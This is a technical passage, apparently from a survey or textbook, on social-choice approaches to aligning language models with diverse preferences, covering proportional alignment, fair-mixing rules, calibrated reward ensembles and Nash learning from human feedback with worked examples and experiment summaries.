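The model's output distribution is a mixture over authors, as in a weighted random dictatorship. This remains true when the model produces text one token at a time, because each new token shifts the weights towards authors who would have written it. The "dictator" therefore emerges gradually over the course of a response. This holds only if the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Many deployments sharpen them first, which favours the majority.

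An author's weight depends on the prompt as well as on how much text they wrote. The prompt enters through $q_n(x)$, the probability that author $n$ would write it. A question about vaccines in the style of a medical journal gives more weight to people who write for medical journals than the same question does in the style of an angry forum post. People who never write about vaccines have no weight in either case. Developers also change the weights when they filter the data, remove duplicates or repeat sources they consider good.

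The bigger difficulty is that people can write sentences they wouldn't vote for. A novelist writes a murderer's lines without endorsing them. On the web, a list of exam questions often continues with another question, which is nobody's favourite reply to the first one. So $q_n$ describes what author $n$ tends to write after a given text, whereas a random dictatorship requires the answer author $n$ would most like a model to give.

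The theorems about random dictatorship therefore don't apply to pretrained models. Random dictatorship is ex post efficient only if each person contributes just a first choice, but a pretrained model gives some probability to a common misspelling even if every author, including those who make the mistake, would prefer the correct spelling. Strategyproofness requires weights that people can't influence, but authors can increase theirs by publishing more. An idealized pretrained model is accurately described as a mixture over authors, weighted by text and context, whereas calling it a random dictatorship also suggests that the authors were choosing.

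The mixture still affects the finished assistant, because in standard RLHF the pretrained model, usually after some fine-tuning, serves as the reference model. A KL penalty toward that model therefore gives influence over the assistant's output to whoever happened to write a lot of text resembling the prompt.

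## Proportionality

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. A is the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule always outputs A. A proportional rule outputs A 60% of the time and B 40%. Any rule that gives B some probability violates Condorcet consistency, even if that probability is less than 40%.

If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a model that always outputs A gives the majority the answer they want every time and the minority theirs never. If the model samples in proportion to these preferences, a randomly drawn person gets their preferred answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Proportional sampling therefore lowers the average by eight percentage points but raises the minority's chance from zero to 40%. Kim and colleagues also argue that it is more stable. If measured support for A moves from 49%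 to 51%, a change that ordinary sampling error could produce, a majority rule switches from always outputting B to always outputting A. The proportional policy raises the probability of A by two percentage points.

Their formal version of the ideal is *population-proportional alignment*. Write $w(y)$ for the first-choice share of response $y$. The axiom requires

$$\pi(y) \ge \alpha\, w(y) \quad \text{for every response } y,$$

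where $\alpha$ is positive and at most 1. Because $\alpha$ may depend on the profile and may be tiny, the bare axiom only rules out giving zero probability to a response that somebody ranks first. Even that much is incompatible with Condorcet consistency, as the 60–40 case shows. The useful information is in the size of $\alpha$. Random dictatorship has $\alpha = 1$ for every profile.

### What comparisons reveal about first choices

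Methods that use only pairwise shares can't implement random dictatorship, because the two groups of two people, one with first choices red and green and the other with blue and green, have the same pairwise shares. But the shares still rule out many possibilities, and Kim and colleagues build a policy from those that remain.

They call a list of first-choice shares *feasible* if some profile has both those first-choice shares and the observed pairwise shares. The exact feasible set is hard to describe, but a simple bound contains it. Anyone who ranks $y$ first also prefers $y$ to each rival, so $w(y)$ can't exceed any of $y$'s pairwise shares. In particular, it can't exceed the smallest:

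$$w(y) \le u(y), \qquad u(y) = \min_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y').$$

In the two groups of two, $u$ is one half for every colour, so the bound allows any first-choice shares in which no colour has more than half. A third population, R ≻ G ≻ B with B ≻ G ≻ R, also makes every pairwise share one half. All the allowed shares are feasible, because mixing the three populations in different proportions produces every one of them.

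The proposed policy gives each response probability in proportion to its bound:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}.$$

Since $w(y) \le u(y)$, the ratio $\pi(y)/w(y)$ is at least $1/\sum_z u(z)$. A developer can compute this lower bound from the comparisons alone, without knowing the true first-choice shares, so it serves as a certificate of the policy's proportionality. In the groups of two, the policy gives each colour a probability of one third, and the certificate is 2/3. This bound is exact because a colour that half the group ranks first gets a third of the probability.

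The result is better in the five-person example. Red's smallest pairwise share is 0.4 (against blue), blue's is 0.6, and green's is 0, because nobody prefers green to red. These add up to 1, so the certificate is 1 and the policy is 40% red and 60% blue, exactly as under random dictatorship. Preference matching, fitted to the same comparisons, put red ahead of blue and gave green some probability. Here green gets none, because $u = 0$ for any response that everyone ranks below the same other response. The policy is therefore always ex post efficient.

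With $M$ responses, no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for all populations. Suppose every pairwise share is one half. Any policy gives some response a probability of at most $1/M$. These shares are consistent with a population in which half the people rank that response first and the other half rank it last. In that population, the ratio of the response's probability to the share of people who rank it first is at most $2/M$.

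The policy above always reaches this upper bound. For any two responses, $u(y) + u(y') \le P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$. Summing over all pairs gives $\sum_z u(z) \le M/2$, so the certificate is at least $2/M$.

For open-ended text, $M$ is so large that a guarantee of $2/M$ is worthless. The certificate for a particular prompt can still be good if nearly every response loses almost unanimously to some other response. That seems plausible for gibberish, but much less so for the many sensible answers to a question about politics.

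### When a group misreports

Kim and colleagues pair the first axiom with *population-bounded manipulability*, which limits what a group can achieve by misreporting its rankings. If everyone who ranks $y$ first reports whatever rankings they like and everyone else reports honestly, the resulting probability of $y$ must be at most $\gamma_1 w(y) + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1 > 0$ and $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$. A group can therefore make its favourite certain only if it is the whole population.

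Borda, and therefore idealized RLHF, violates this axiom. Suppose that 30% of people hold A ≻ B ≻ C, 45% hold B ≻ A ≻ C, and 25% hold C ≻ A ≻ B. The average Borda scores are 1.3 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C, so A wins. If B's supporters instead report B ≻ C ≻ A, A's score drops to 0.85, C's rises to 0.95, and B wins. By falsely ranking A last, 45% of the population has raised its favourite's probability from 0 to 1. Maximal lotteries also violate the axiom. Kim and colleagues construct a population in which one third of the people can push their favourite's probability arbitrarily close to 1.

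Under their own policy, the same lie achieves little. With honest reports, the bounds for A, B and C are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.25, which give a policy of 44% A, 36% B and 20% C. After the misreport, A's bound falls to 0.30, the three bounds add up to 1, and the policy becomes 30% A, 45% B and 25% C. B gains nine points, which brings it exactly to its supporters' share of the population and corrects an error caused by the lack of first-choice data.

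The general guarantee is looser. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share $w$ can get at most

$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w} \le \frac{1 + w}{2},$$

where $u$ is its favourite's bound. The left side is 0.45 in the example, so the group reached its limit. The right side, which is what establishes the axiom, is weak for small groups: it would let 10% of the population have its way 55% of the time. The proof also shows that no group gains by hiding its first choice, so any profitable lie concerns the lower ranks. Individual strategyproofness is a stricter requirement, and the policy does not satisfy it.

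### Moving towards the Condorcet winner

A developer may want something between shares and majorities. Kim and colleagues offer a one-parameter family,

$$\pi(y) \propto u(y)\, e^{\kappa u(y)}, \qquad \kappa \ge 0.$$

At $\kappa = 0$ this is the proportional policy. As $\kappa$ grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the largest $u$. If there is a Condorcet winner, its $u is above one half because it beats each rival by majority, and every other response has a $u$ below one half because it loses to the winner. The rule is therefore Condorcet-consistent in the limit. For the five people, blue has a probability of about 92% at $\kappa = 10$.

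Convergence is slow when majorities are narrow. A Condorcet winner is sure to have probability $q$ once

$$\kappa \ge \frac{1}{u - \frac12} \log\frac{(M-1)\,q}{1-q}.$$

With 20 responses and a winner whose closest contest is 60–40, a guarantee of 90% needs a $\kappa$ of about 51. (The paper's appendix has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator inside the logarithm, which is too generous. For two responses at 51–49 it would promise the winner 60% at $\kappa = 0$, where the winner actually gets 51%.)

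### The experiments

The first test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, taken from the MovieLens ratings database. In each of 50 runs, Kim and colleagues drew 100,000 comparisons and computed the policies without a neural network. They measured $\alpha$ and the *win rate*, the probability that a random person prefers the policy's film to one drawn uniformly.

RLHF had a win rate of 0.778 and Nash learning from human feedback 0.771, both with an $\alpha$ of zero. The proportional policy had an $\alpha$ of 0.487, so every film got at least about half of its first-choice share, but its win rate was only 0.599. As $\kappa$ increased, the results moved smoothly from those of the proportional policy to those of RLHF. The average bound $u$ was 0.189, which adds up to about 3.8 over the 20 films and guarantees an $\alpha$ of at least 0.26, a little over half the measured value. A single group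 that manipulated its feedback gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the new method with $\kappa = 1$.

Proportionality greatly reduced how much people liked the films they were shown here. Presumably most of the films are somebody's favourite, and a policy that shows every favourite some of the time often gives people a film they like less than one picked at random.

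For language models, the bound $u(y)$ is harder to obtain because it is a minimum over all possible rivals. Kim and colleagues train an auxiliary model that takes a prompt and a response and proposes the rival most likely to beat that response. They then train the policy towards the resulting target. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on three tasks. In the first, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. The other two used 52,000 prompts with one comparison each and a simulated population split 80–20 in its preferences. One task contrasted answers for schoolchildren with answers for doctoral students, and the other contrasted friendly with unfriendly answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) as the baseline and measured the win rate against the model before fine-tuning.

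| Task | Measure | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 0.616 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Colours | α | 0.088 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| Expertise | α | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.848 |
| Style | α | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The trade-off appears in the colours task, but proportionality is disappointingly low. With ten responses, the exact policy has an $\alpha$ of at least 0.2 for every possible population, but the trained model reached only 0.088. Sampling error and the KL penalty used in training are likely causes.

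The results on longer text are weaker still. With two kinds of answer, the formula reproduces the population shares exactly, so $\alpha$ should be 1. In the expertise task it was 0.143, hardly better than DPO's. If the under-served group was the minority, as seems likely, its kind of answer appeared about 3% of the time instead of 20%. Kim and colleagues attribute the blurred trade-off largely to GPT-4.1, which they used to assign each output to a group, and they fairly describe the results as initial evidence of scalability. The experiments support the mathematics on a list of 20 films, but so far give little reason to expect proportional answers from a language model.

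### What first choices leave out

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their axiom ignores everything below the top of each ranking. In the earlier case, where three people have different favourites but the same second choice, that second choice has a fair share of zero under the axiom because nobody ranks it first.

Their policy does better here than one that fully satisfies their axiom. The shared response wins each of its contests by two to one and has $u = 2/3$, while each favourite has $u = 1/3$. The policy therefore gives the shared response 40% and each favourite 20%. This falls short of the axiom, with $\alpha = 0.6$, because each favourite should get a third. The shortfall comes from lacking information about first choices, and here it happens to favour the compromise. Each person gets one of their top two responses 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time under random dictatorship.

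We can't tell from rankings alone whether the compromise is good, because a ranking doesn't show whether someone's second choice is nearly as good as their first or nearly as bad as their last. Drawing lots among the three people's favourites is wasteful if they all find the shared response perfectly acceptable, but the shared response is a poor compromise if they find it almost worthless.

### Fair shares under approval ballots

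A coarse way to answer this question is to use an *approval ballot*, on which each person marks all the responses they find acceptable. A person's satisfaction $U_i$ is then the total probability of the responses they marked. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) uses this model for problems such as dividing broadcasting time between languages, but the mathematics is the same for a policy. If the three people above all approve the shared response, giving it probability 1 satisfies everyone completely.

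With $n$ people, each one has a claim to $1/n$ of the probability. Four requirements build on this idea:

- *Individual fair share*: every person has $U_i \ge 1/n$.
- *Unanimous fair share*: in a group of $s$ people with identical ballots, everyone has $U_i \ge s/n$.
- *Average fair share*: if $s$ people have at least one approved response in common, their average satisfaction is at least $s/n$.
- *Core fair share*: no group of $s$ people can do better with its own $s/n$ of the probability. That is, the group has no way to distribute $s/n$ over responses that leaves each member at least as satisfied as the actual lottery does and some member more satisfied.

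Population-proportional alignment with $\alpha = 1$ amounts to unanimous fair share for people who each approve a single response. Average fair share and core fair share also protect groups whose members approve some, but not all, of the same responses.

*Fair mixing* gives an example of a lottery that satisfies average fair share but not core fair share. Four people submit the ballots {a}, {a, b}, {b} and {c}, and the lottery is 35% a, 35% b and 30% c, which gives them satisfactions of 0.35, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.30. Average fair share holds because the first two people, who share a, average 0.525, more than the required half. The same is true of the second and third, who share b, and the fourth has more than the required quarter. Core fair share fails because the first three people have a claim to three quarters of the probability. If they split it equally between a and b, they would get 0.375,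 0.75 and 0.375, which is better for all three.

The *Nash product rule*, named after John Nash, who used the same product in his theory of bargaining, chooses the lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's satisfactions, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. In the example, the product is $p_a (p_a + p_b)\, p_b\, p_c$, which is largest at $p_a = p_b = 3/8$ and $p_c = 1/4$. The first three people now have exactly what they could secure for themselves, and the fourth has a quarter. If the second person had to name a single favourite, say a, random dictatorship would give a one half and b one quarter, so the first person would do twice as well as the third, although their original ballots are mirror images.

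The rule always satisfies core and average fair share, and the proof is short. Let $U_i^*$ be the satisfactions at the optimum and $U_i$ those under any other lottery. Moving slightly towards the other lottery can't raise the sum of logarithms, so its derivative in that direction is not positive:

$$\sum_i \frac{U_i - U_i^*}{U_i^*} \le 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \sum_i \frac{U_i}{U_i^*} \le n.$$

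Suppose a group of $s$ people could object. Then some lottery would satisfy $\frac{s}{n} U_i \ge U_i^*$ for every member, strictly for at least one. Each member's ratio $U_i/U_i^*$ would be at least $n/s$, and at least one would be larger, so the group's ratios alone would add up to more than $n$, which is impossible. For average fair share, take the other lottery to be a response that the whole group approves. Then $U_i = 1$ for every member, so the sum of $1/U_i^*$ over the group is at most $n$. The harmonic mean of the members' satisfactions $U_i^*$ is therefore at least $s/n$, and their average is at least as large.

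The conflict with majorities remains. If three people approve only A and two approve only B, the Nash product rule outputs A 60% of the time.

The Nash lottery also has drawbacks. Aziz and his co-authors simulated 100 random profiles for each of 36 combinations of group size and number of options, each ranging from 3 to 20. In the worst profile, the lottery achieved 69.5% of the highest possible total satisfaction. For the 60–40 split, it achieves 0.52/0.6, or 87%. People can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, and an additional approval can lower a response's probability.

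Simpler rules avoid some of these defects but give weaker guarantees. The *conditional utilitarian rule* of *Fair mixing* is a random dictatorship in which the person drawn must pick, among the responses they approve, one with the most support from others. It is strategyproof and satisfies unanimous fair share, but it can choose a distribution when another would make everyone better off. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule that gives each person an equal part of the probability to assign. At each step, the rule selects the response approved by the most people who still have probability left, and those people assign all of theirs to it. An extra approval never lowers a response's probability, and any group whose members all approve some response gets at least half of the average satisfaction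 that average fair share requires.

Applying any of these rules to language models would require people to judge each response separately. Pairwise comparisons don't determine approval ballots, because someone who picks $y$ over $y'$ may find both acceptable or neither.

### An ensemble of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) still uses comparisons, but replaces the single reward model with a small collection of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The collection is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, the total weight of the reward models that score $y$ above $y'$ equals the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The calibration error $\varepsilon$ is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

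For the five people, two reward models are enough to reproduce every pairwise share, which the single Bradley–Terry reward could not do. One has weight 0.4 and ranks red first, then green, then blue. The other has weight 0.6 and ranks blue first, then red, then green. A developer can train one policy per reward model and, for each request, draw one of the policies according to the weights. The output is red 40% of the time and blue 60%, which is again the random dictatorship. The developer could also, for example, show the user one answer from each policy or let users choose a policy.

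The method needs no predefined groups or information about who the annotators are, so it can't recover the actual groups, and Halpern and colleagues aim only for some ensemble that fits. This matters for proportionality because calibration on pairs alone doesn't guarantee anything about first choices. In the groups of two, the ensemble of R ≻ B ≻ G and G ≻ B ≻ R is perfectly calibrated for both populations. If the real people hold B ≻ R ≻ G and G ≻ R ≻ B, the sampled output never includes blue, which half of them rank first, and $\alpha$ is zero. Kim and colleagues' policy hedges across all the feasible populations and secures an $\alpha$ of 2/3.

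Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ reward models, for the same reason that opinion polls work. Suppose the ensemble consists of the preferences of $k$ people drawn at random. If a share $p$ of the population prefers $y$ to $y'$, the expected squared error of the sample's share is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some sample must do at least as well as the average one, so 25 reward models can bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.01, a typical gap of ten percentage points. The number doesn't depend on how many people or responses there are. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfect ensemble in general (unless P = NP), even for one prompt with exactly known shares.

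They also worry that a calibrated ensemble might include a reward model with extreme views, and they prove that a developer can remove such outliers without changing the ensemble much. A reward model is an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random person on a random pair is more than $c$ times that of the best possible reward model, plus a margin that depends on $\varepsilon$. The total weight of the outliers is at most $1/(c-1)$. This result is of little use on contested questions. In MultiPref, one of the paper's own datasets, the average majority was 63%, so even the best reward model disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. With $c = 3$, an outlier would have to disagree more than 111% of the time, so no reward model could count as one.

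In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble greedily. They train the first reward model on the fractions of annotators who chose each response, train each later model on the remaining error, and readjust the weights after each step. They tested this with Llama-3-8B, another small open model, on four datasets with several judgments per pair, three from human annotators and one from automated scores. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four reward models often had a lower calibration error than any single ranking of the responses could, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

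The benchmark is a hypothetical model that sides with the majority on every pair, so it predicts shares of only 0 or 1. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward also predicts intermediate shares, so beating the benchmark doesn't show that the ensemble predicts them better than Bradley–Terry does. Halpern and colleagues justify the benchmark by noting that the order of the rewards largely determines the trained policy, but they trained no policies. To check that the reward models differed, they had each one rank 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts, and found distinct rankings. It is still unknown how closely the outputs of a full set of policies would match a population.

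Halpern and colleagues would like the total weight of the reward models that rank a response first among several to match the share of people who rank it first. They point out that pairwise data isn't enough for this, and that annotators would have to rank larger sets or pick the best of several responses. For the two groups of two people, one question is enough to tell the groups apart: which of the three colours each person likes best.

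## Nash learning from human feedback

While the methods of the last section try to give each group its share of the output, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. NLHF uses only pairwise shares, so it can't distinguish the two groups of two people either.

### The game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set up a contest between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Each produces a response to the same prompt, and a randomly drawn person picks the one they prefer. The first policy wins with probability

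$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y'),$$

where a response counts as winning half the time against itself. NLHF looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

If both sides play such a policy, neither can do better by changing its own policy alone, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*.

For the five people, the policy that always answers blue wins 60% of the time against red or green and 50% of the time against itself. Every other policy wins less than half the time against it, so the equilibrium is to answer blue with probability 1. RLHF without a penalty gives red instead.

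If three people rank the colours R ≻ G ≻ B, G ≻ B ≻ R and B ≻ R ≻ G, then red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, each by two to one. Any fixed colour therefore loses two thirds of the time to some other colour. The equilibrium is the policy that outputs each colour a third of the time, which wins exactly half its contests against every opponent.

### Why the equilibrium is a maximal lottery

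Let $M(y, y')$ be the margin of $y$ over $y'$, and let $M(\pi, \pi')$ be its average when $y$ is drawn from $\pi$ and $y'$ from $\pi'$. Then $\pi$ is a maximal lottery if $M(\pi, \pi') \ge 0$ for every $\pi'$.

Suppose first that nobody is indifferent between two different responses. The two shares in each pair add up to 1, so $M(y,y') = 2P(y \succ y') - 1$. Averaging over both policies gives

$$M(\pi, \pi') = 2P(\pi \succ \pi') - 1.$$

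A lottery is therefore maximal exactly when it wins at least half the time against every opponent. No policy can guarantee more than half, because the opponent can copy it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy does guarantee half. So the solutions of the NLHF problem are exactly the maximal lotteries, and NLHF has their properties, including Condorcet consistency. Halpern and colleagues state that this holds when there is one prompt, finitely many candidate responses, and no penalty for deviating from a reference model.

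To allow for indifference, Maura-Rivero and colleagues count half of the indifferent people on each side, so the payoff becomes $P(y \succ y') + \tfrac12 P(y \sim y')$, where $P(y \sim y')$ is the share of people who are indifferent. The shares who prefer $y$, prefer $y'$, and are indifferent add up to 1, so the margin is again twice the payoff minus 1, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The half point for ties matters even if every person has a strict ranking, because every response ties with itself. Suppose that A beats B by 60 to 40 and ties count for nothing. A policy then scores zero whenever it gives the same response as its opponent, so being unpredictable helps. The policy with the best guaranteed score gives A only 40% of the time.

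Most annotation tools require people to choose one of the two responses. If indifferent annotators choose at random, the recorded shares already give each response half a point, on average. If they tend to pick whichever response comes first on the screen, the shares are biased unless the developer randomizes the order.

### The preference model

The first step in practice is to estimate the shares. Munos and colleagues train a *preference model*, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates how likely a random person is to prefer the first. Training can start from a language model that can already compare answers, and then adjust it to fit human choices. Because the network scores pairs, it can represent the three-colour cycle. No reward model can, because it would have to score red above green, green above blue and blue above red.

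A preference model also removes a defect of RLHF, whose winner for the five people depended on how often the developer showed them green. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so with unlimited data it reaches the same answer however often each pair comes up, as long as every pair comes up sometimes. Munos and colleagues call the preference model "essentially" independent of the data distribution. With limited data, the distribution can still affect the answer, because the network will be least accurate on the kinds of pairs it has seen least.

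### Self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the equilibrium can be found by training one model instead of two competing models, which takes more compute and is often unstable. Their algorithm, *self-play preference optimization* (SPO), samples several responses from the current policy and compares each with the others. The fraction of comparisons that a response wins becomes its reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning step. The process then repeats with the updated policy.

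The rewards change as the policy changes. If the policy for the five people starts with equal probabilities for the three colours, red wins 63% of its comparisons, blue 57% and green 30%. The first updates favour red, the Borda winner. They also make green rarer, and once green falls below a fifth of the output, blue wins more often than red and eventually replaces it as the most likely output.

The guarantee rests on *regret*, the amount by which the best fixed policy would have outscored the policies actually used. Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ be the policies over $T$ rounds. A no-regret learning method ensures that, for every fixed policy $q$,

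$$\sum_{t=1}^T M(q, \pi_t) - \sum_{t=1}^T M(\pi_t, \pi_t) \le \mathrm{Reg}(T),$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ shrinks to zero. A policy ties with itself, so the second sum is zero. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$M(q, \bar\pi) \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}, \qquad \bar\pi = \frac{\pi_1 + \dots + \pi_T}{T}.$$

No policy beats the average $\bar\pi$ by more than a vanishing margin, so the average approaches a maximal lottery.

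### Why the final policy can miss

That result is about the average of all the policies, and developers normally deploy the last one. In the three-colour cycle the two come apart. Consider a standard no-regret update with step size $\eta$,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta M(y, \pi_t)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta M(y,\pi_t)},$$

and measure the distance to the equilibrium $p$ by KL divergence. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over $p$ gives

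$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \eta M(p, \pi_t).$$

In the cycle, $p$ is the equal mixture, which ties with everything, so the last term is zero. $\log Z_t$ is never negative, because the exponential function is convex and $\pi_t$ ties with itself. So unless the policy starts at the equilibrium, every step takes it further away. The policy shifts from mostly red to mostly blue to mostly green and back in widening loops, while the average approaches equal thirds.

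This cannot happen when there is a Condorcet winner, because $p$ then beats every other policy, so the last term is positive and, with small enough steps, outweighs $\log Z_t$. The final policy fails only when the equilibrium is mixed, which is also the only case where a lottery can improve on a fixed answer.

A developer could store every past version of the model and draw one at random for each request, but this is impractical for large models. Munos and colleagues propose a more practical approximation, Nash-EMA, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters, although this is not the same as averaging output probabilities.

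Their other algorithm, Nash-MD, uses *mirror descent*, a family of methods that includes the multiplicative update above. It first pulls the current policy towards the reference model and then improves on the result:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

Here the target is $p_\beta$, the equilibrium of a game in which both policies pay a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The same kind of calculation as before now gives

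$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta\beta)\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\beta \,\|\, \pi_t) + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the distance and adds a small error, which disappears if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The final policy therefore converges, so there is no need to store the earlier ones. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) draws the same contrast between SPO's mixture of policies and Nash-MD's final policy.

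Nash-MD's guarantee covers the final policy, but only for the penalized game, whose equilibrium generally differs from the maximal lottery. At $\beta = 0$ the fraction removed is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. SPO's guarantee does apply to the maximal lottery, but only for the average policy. Both proofs assume that the policy is a table in which the probability of each response can be set freely, and this assumption doesn't hold for a neural network.

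One can get both, in principle, by solving the penalized game, making the solution the new reference model, and repeating. If $\pi_k$ is the reference in round $k$ and $\pi_{k+1}$ is the exact equilibrium of that round's game, then for any maximal lottery $p$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{k+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, \pi_k),$$

so the policy gets closer to $p$ for as long as it keeps changing. Training has to solve each game well for this to help, and the original reference model loses its restraining effect.

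Later algorithms vary the opponent and the penalties. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a version of Nash-MD whose opponent can be adjusted between the current policy and the policy that generated the original data. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies mirror descent to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. It penalizes distance from both the reference model and the previous policy. The second penalty is meant to make learning more stable.

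### What the KL penalty changes

Practical versions of NLHF keep a KL penalty, as RLHF does. At the equilibrium of the penalized game, each response's probability satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta}.$$

This is the RLHF formula with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. Halpern and colleagues note that the equilibrium exists and is unique. (A guarantee about average welfare also survives the penalty.)

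Exact Condorcet consistency doesn't survive. As with preference matching, every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. Solving the equation for the five people, with a reference model that gives the colours equal chances, yields:

| β | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |

In the last row, red is ahead of blue. A strong penalty keeps both policies near the reference model, so a response gains probability according to how often it is preferred to the reference model's responses, which is a Borda score weighted by the reference model. Red overtakes blue when green exceeds a fifth of the output, the same threshold as before, which happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.43. Besides moving probability away from the Condorcet winner, the penalty can therefore bring back the voting rule that NLHF was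 meant to replace.

The reference model also has more influence than under RLHF with the same $\beta$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. But the reference model's probabilities for two passages of a hundred tokens can easily differ by a factor of many billions, and then the more probable passage remains more probable after training, whatever people prefer.

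### The colour experiment

In the Gemma 2 2b experiment, where RLHF chose red for the five people, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested SPO and two other populations, again with 2,048 comparisons each. RLHF and SPO both updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but SPO used win rates as rewards instead of a reward model's scores. Neither method used a KL penalty.

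| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two people R ≻ G ≻ B, three B ≻ R ≻ G | Red, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| The same five without green | Blue, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| The three-person cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows agree with the theory. Adding green, which is nobody's first choice, switched RLHF from blue to red but did not change SPO's result. With three colours, each pair came up about 680 times, so a 60–40 majority is very unlikely to be due to chance.

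The third row is weaker evidence because Maura-Rivero and colleagues gave SPO, but not RLHF, an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading out its answers. They also made a tenth of each SPO batch a uniform sample of the three colours. In a balanced cycle the equilibrium is the equal mixture, which an entropy bonus would also produce without any preference data. All three colours have the same Borda score in this population, so the preferences did not favour RLHF's choice of green, and with the same bonus RLHF might have spread out its answers too. A cycle with unequal majorities and an equilibrium of, say, 50%, 30% and 20% would have been a better test.

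SPO also skipped the hardest part of NLHF, learning a preference model, because it looked up the preference shares in a table of the comparisons. In open-ended text, hardly any pair of responses comes up twice, so a preference model has to estimate most shares from other pairs and can get them wrong. The policy could also sample all three colours in every batch, whereas with longer answers self-play only compares responses the policy already produces.

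Other experiments used richer tasks but don't fill this gap. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control problems, including some with cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. Comparisons from a single automated judge can show whether the summaries improved by that judge's standards, but not whether training settled a disagreement between people in the way the theory predicts.

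### When the equilibrium mixes

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair of responses is tied, the unpenalized equilibrium puts all its probability on one response exactly when that response is a Condorcet winner. The "if" direction is Condorcet consistency. Conversely, if always giving the same response is an equilibrium, no other response beats that response, so without ties it beats all the others.

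A mixed equilibrium needs at least three responses. If it had only two, one would beat the other and so win more than half the time against the mixture, which an equilibrium doesn't allow.

A cycle among three responses does not guarantee a mixed equilibrium, because a fourth response may beat all three. Even without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium can give zero probability to a response in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a cycle, where the equilibrium gives positive probability to only three.

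They present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. How well it does so depends on how the probabilities come out. Suppose that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ by a margin $a$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ by $b$, and $y_3$ beats $y_1$ by $c$. Every response must tie with the mixture, which gives

$$\pi(y_1) = \frac{b}{a+b+c}, \qquad \pi(y_2) = \frac{c}{a+b+c}, \qquad \pi(y_3) = \frac{a}{a+b+c}.$$

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin in the one contest it takes no part in.

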